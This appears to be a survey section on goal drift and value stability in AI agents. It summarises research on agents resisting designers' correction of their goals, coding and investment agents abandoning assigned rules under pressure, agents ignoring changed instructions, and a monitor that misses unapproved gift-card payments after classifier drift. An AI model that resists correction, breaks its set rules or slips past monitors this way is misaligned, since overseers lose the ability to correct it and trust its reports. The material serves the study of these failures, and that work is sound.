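Keeping goals stable can also be harmful, because the theorem applies equally to mistaken and correct goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If it was designed to learn its values gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning them. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected score.

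### Many values and continued learning

Everitt and colleagues' agent has one utility function that it can read and apply exactly. Herd argues in *The alignment stability problem* that the advanced AI people are likely to build will probably have to balance many values instead, encoded in the connections of a neural network, and that it will keep learning after release. As it learns, its interpretation of its goals is likely to change, even if it never decides to change them.

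A system can have several goals without trouble if fixed weights combine them into one utility function, but problems start when learning shifts the weights. Herd suggests that a system with several goals might end up with only one as it reflects on and modifies itself. One proposed reply is that a network's dominant values will steer what it learns in ways that preserve those values. Herd thinks this could prevent a sudden change but not a slow, subtle one.

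Humans offer some evidence that many values can remain stable. Herd observes that people who gain or lose a religion mostly still want to help others and change only their beliefs about how to do it. But human values have to stay stable for only one lifetime, and their stability may depend on continuing rewards, such as the pleasure of making somebody happy. There are also exceptions. In the discussion below the essay, Herd mentions a friend who got divorced after treatment for sleep apnea, because the marriage had been between two sad and angry people and the friend was no longer sad and angry.

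People could also monitor a system and correct its values when they shift. In a 2024 addition, Herd concludes that instruction-following AI would allow this and so solve the stability problem. But it would put competing humans in charge of several self-improving systems, which Herd considers a different and severe problem. The system would also have to let people change its goals, which is the opposite of what Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does.

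### How far language-model agents drift

A language model can drift from its goal without any change to its network, because the text it has read and written affects what it does next. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in a simulated investment fund in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. The agent was instructed to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it was put under pressure to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, through emails and news articles. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget that went to suitable stocks, compared with a run without this pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

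Given only a plain statement of the goal, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profit. Adding that this was their "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions for ten. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell the ones it already held. All the models drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks. An agent that checks only its new actions can therefore leave an old violation in place.

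Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. A long stretch of meaningless text between the instructions and the test caused little drift. Filling the history with nonsensical replies from the agent caused much more, which suggests that agents continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

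Newer models mostly resist such pressure (see the previous section), but *Inherited Goal Drift* also tested the opposite failure, in which an agent keeps its old goal after its instructions change. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit for the remaining ten steps. If the instructions had stayed the same, a drift score would have counted this persistence as success.

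Agents can stop following a constraint within a much shorter run. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout, with ten runs in each condition. Comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini began with no violations but was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task, so a check of only the first task would have missed the problem. The reverse rule held up well. Two of the three models also drifted towards privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from it.

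The longest of these runs come from *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which agents build browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls. Although the software shortens the agent's history several times during a run, the agents almost always kept working on the requested game. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol stayed on its goal 100% of the time in the last quarter of the run, while its adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4%. Nearly all the work outside the plan still served the goal, and much of it was approved after the agent had written the plan.

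Kimi K3 scored 96.1% for staying on its goal, or 99.3% if violations of the rules about how to work are left out, so most of its lapses were broken rules rather than losing track of the game. This matches the difference between reaching a goal and keeping a condition true. The agent can see that the game is unfinished, but nothing in the game shows it the rules. Shortening the history can make this worse, and *The Horizon Gap* cites work by Shiyang Chen (2026) on how shortening can silently erase safety constraints.

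### Agents that rewrite their own files

Some agents also save what they learn in files that they read again later, so one bad entry can affect every later task. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent may store an approach that earned good feedback and reuse it where it is harmful, or it may save a faulty tool and keep using it. These effects are hard to measure because an agent that misbehaves after changing its files might have misbehaved anyway. *SEABench* (2026) criticises earlier tests for not separating failures caused by such changes from other failures, and tries to trace each failure to a particular change.

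In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let agents edit their own stated values. They placed 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each character had a fixed profile and an editable copy that listed its values and moral boundaries. The character could revise the copy when it had gathered enough important memories. Nine runs lasted up to 300 steps each.

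The characters added 111 boundaries, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves. One character with a ruthless profile wrote, "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power." In separate 40-step runs, five of the 25 characters revised their profiles when revision was easiest, and one did when it was hardest. Ng and colleagues caution that a character's stated boundaries may not match its behaviour, and that they tested only one model. Many characters also died before they could revise anything. The results show that agents will rewrite their stated values when invited to, but not that their behaviour changes.

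### When the formula stays the same and its meaning changes

A proof can show that the same formula holds in every version of a system, even if the formula's terms come to refer to something else. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", in which an agent loses its goal, from "binding drift", in which it loses the link between the goal and what the goal is about.

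Alignment researchers illustrate the second problem with an AI designed to make diamonds. As it learns more physics, it may replace its early concept of a diamond with a different one, and then faithfully pursue something its designers never meant. The same problem can arise in a simpler form with the reservoir. If silt builds up under the gauge, the gauge may read 2 when the reservoir is empty, even though the proof that the reading never falls below 1 is still valid.

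Suppose an AI agent must obey G (pay → approved), and a classifier that keeps learning labels which actions are payments. At first it labels both bank transfers and gift cards as payments. A later version labels gift cards as "customer service" instead. The agent then sends gift cards without approval, and the monitor reports no violations because the formula is still true under the new labels.

To rule this out, a new version would also have to show that everything the old predicates count as a violation is still a violation under the new ones. Developers can test this by running the old classifier beside the new one and examining every disagreement. They should keep the *first* classifier for this comparison. If each version is compared only with the one before and differs from it on at most 1% of cases, then after 50 updates the latest could differ from the first on half of all cases.

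Some disagreements with the first classifier will be improvements, because it made mistakes too. Others will involve kinds of payment that didn't exist when its developers trained it, so its classifications of them are unreliable. In both cases, someone has to decide what the rule was for.
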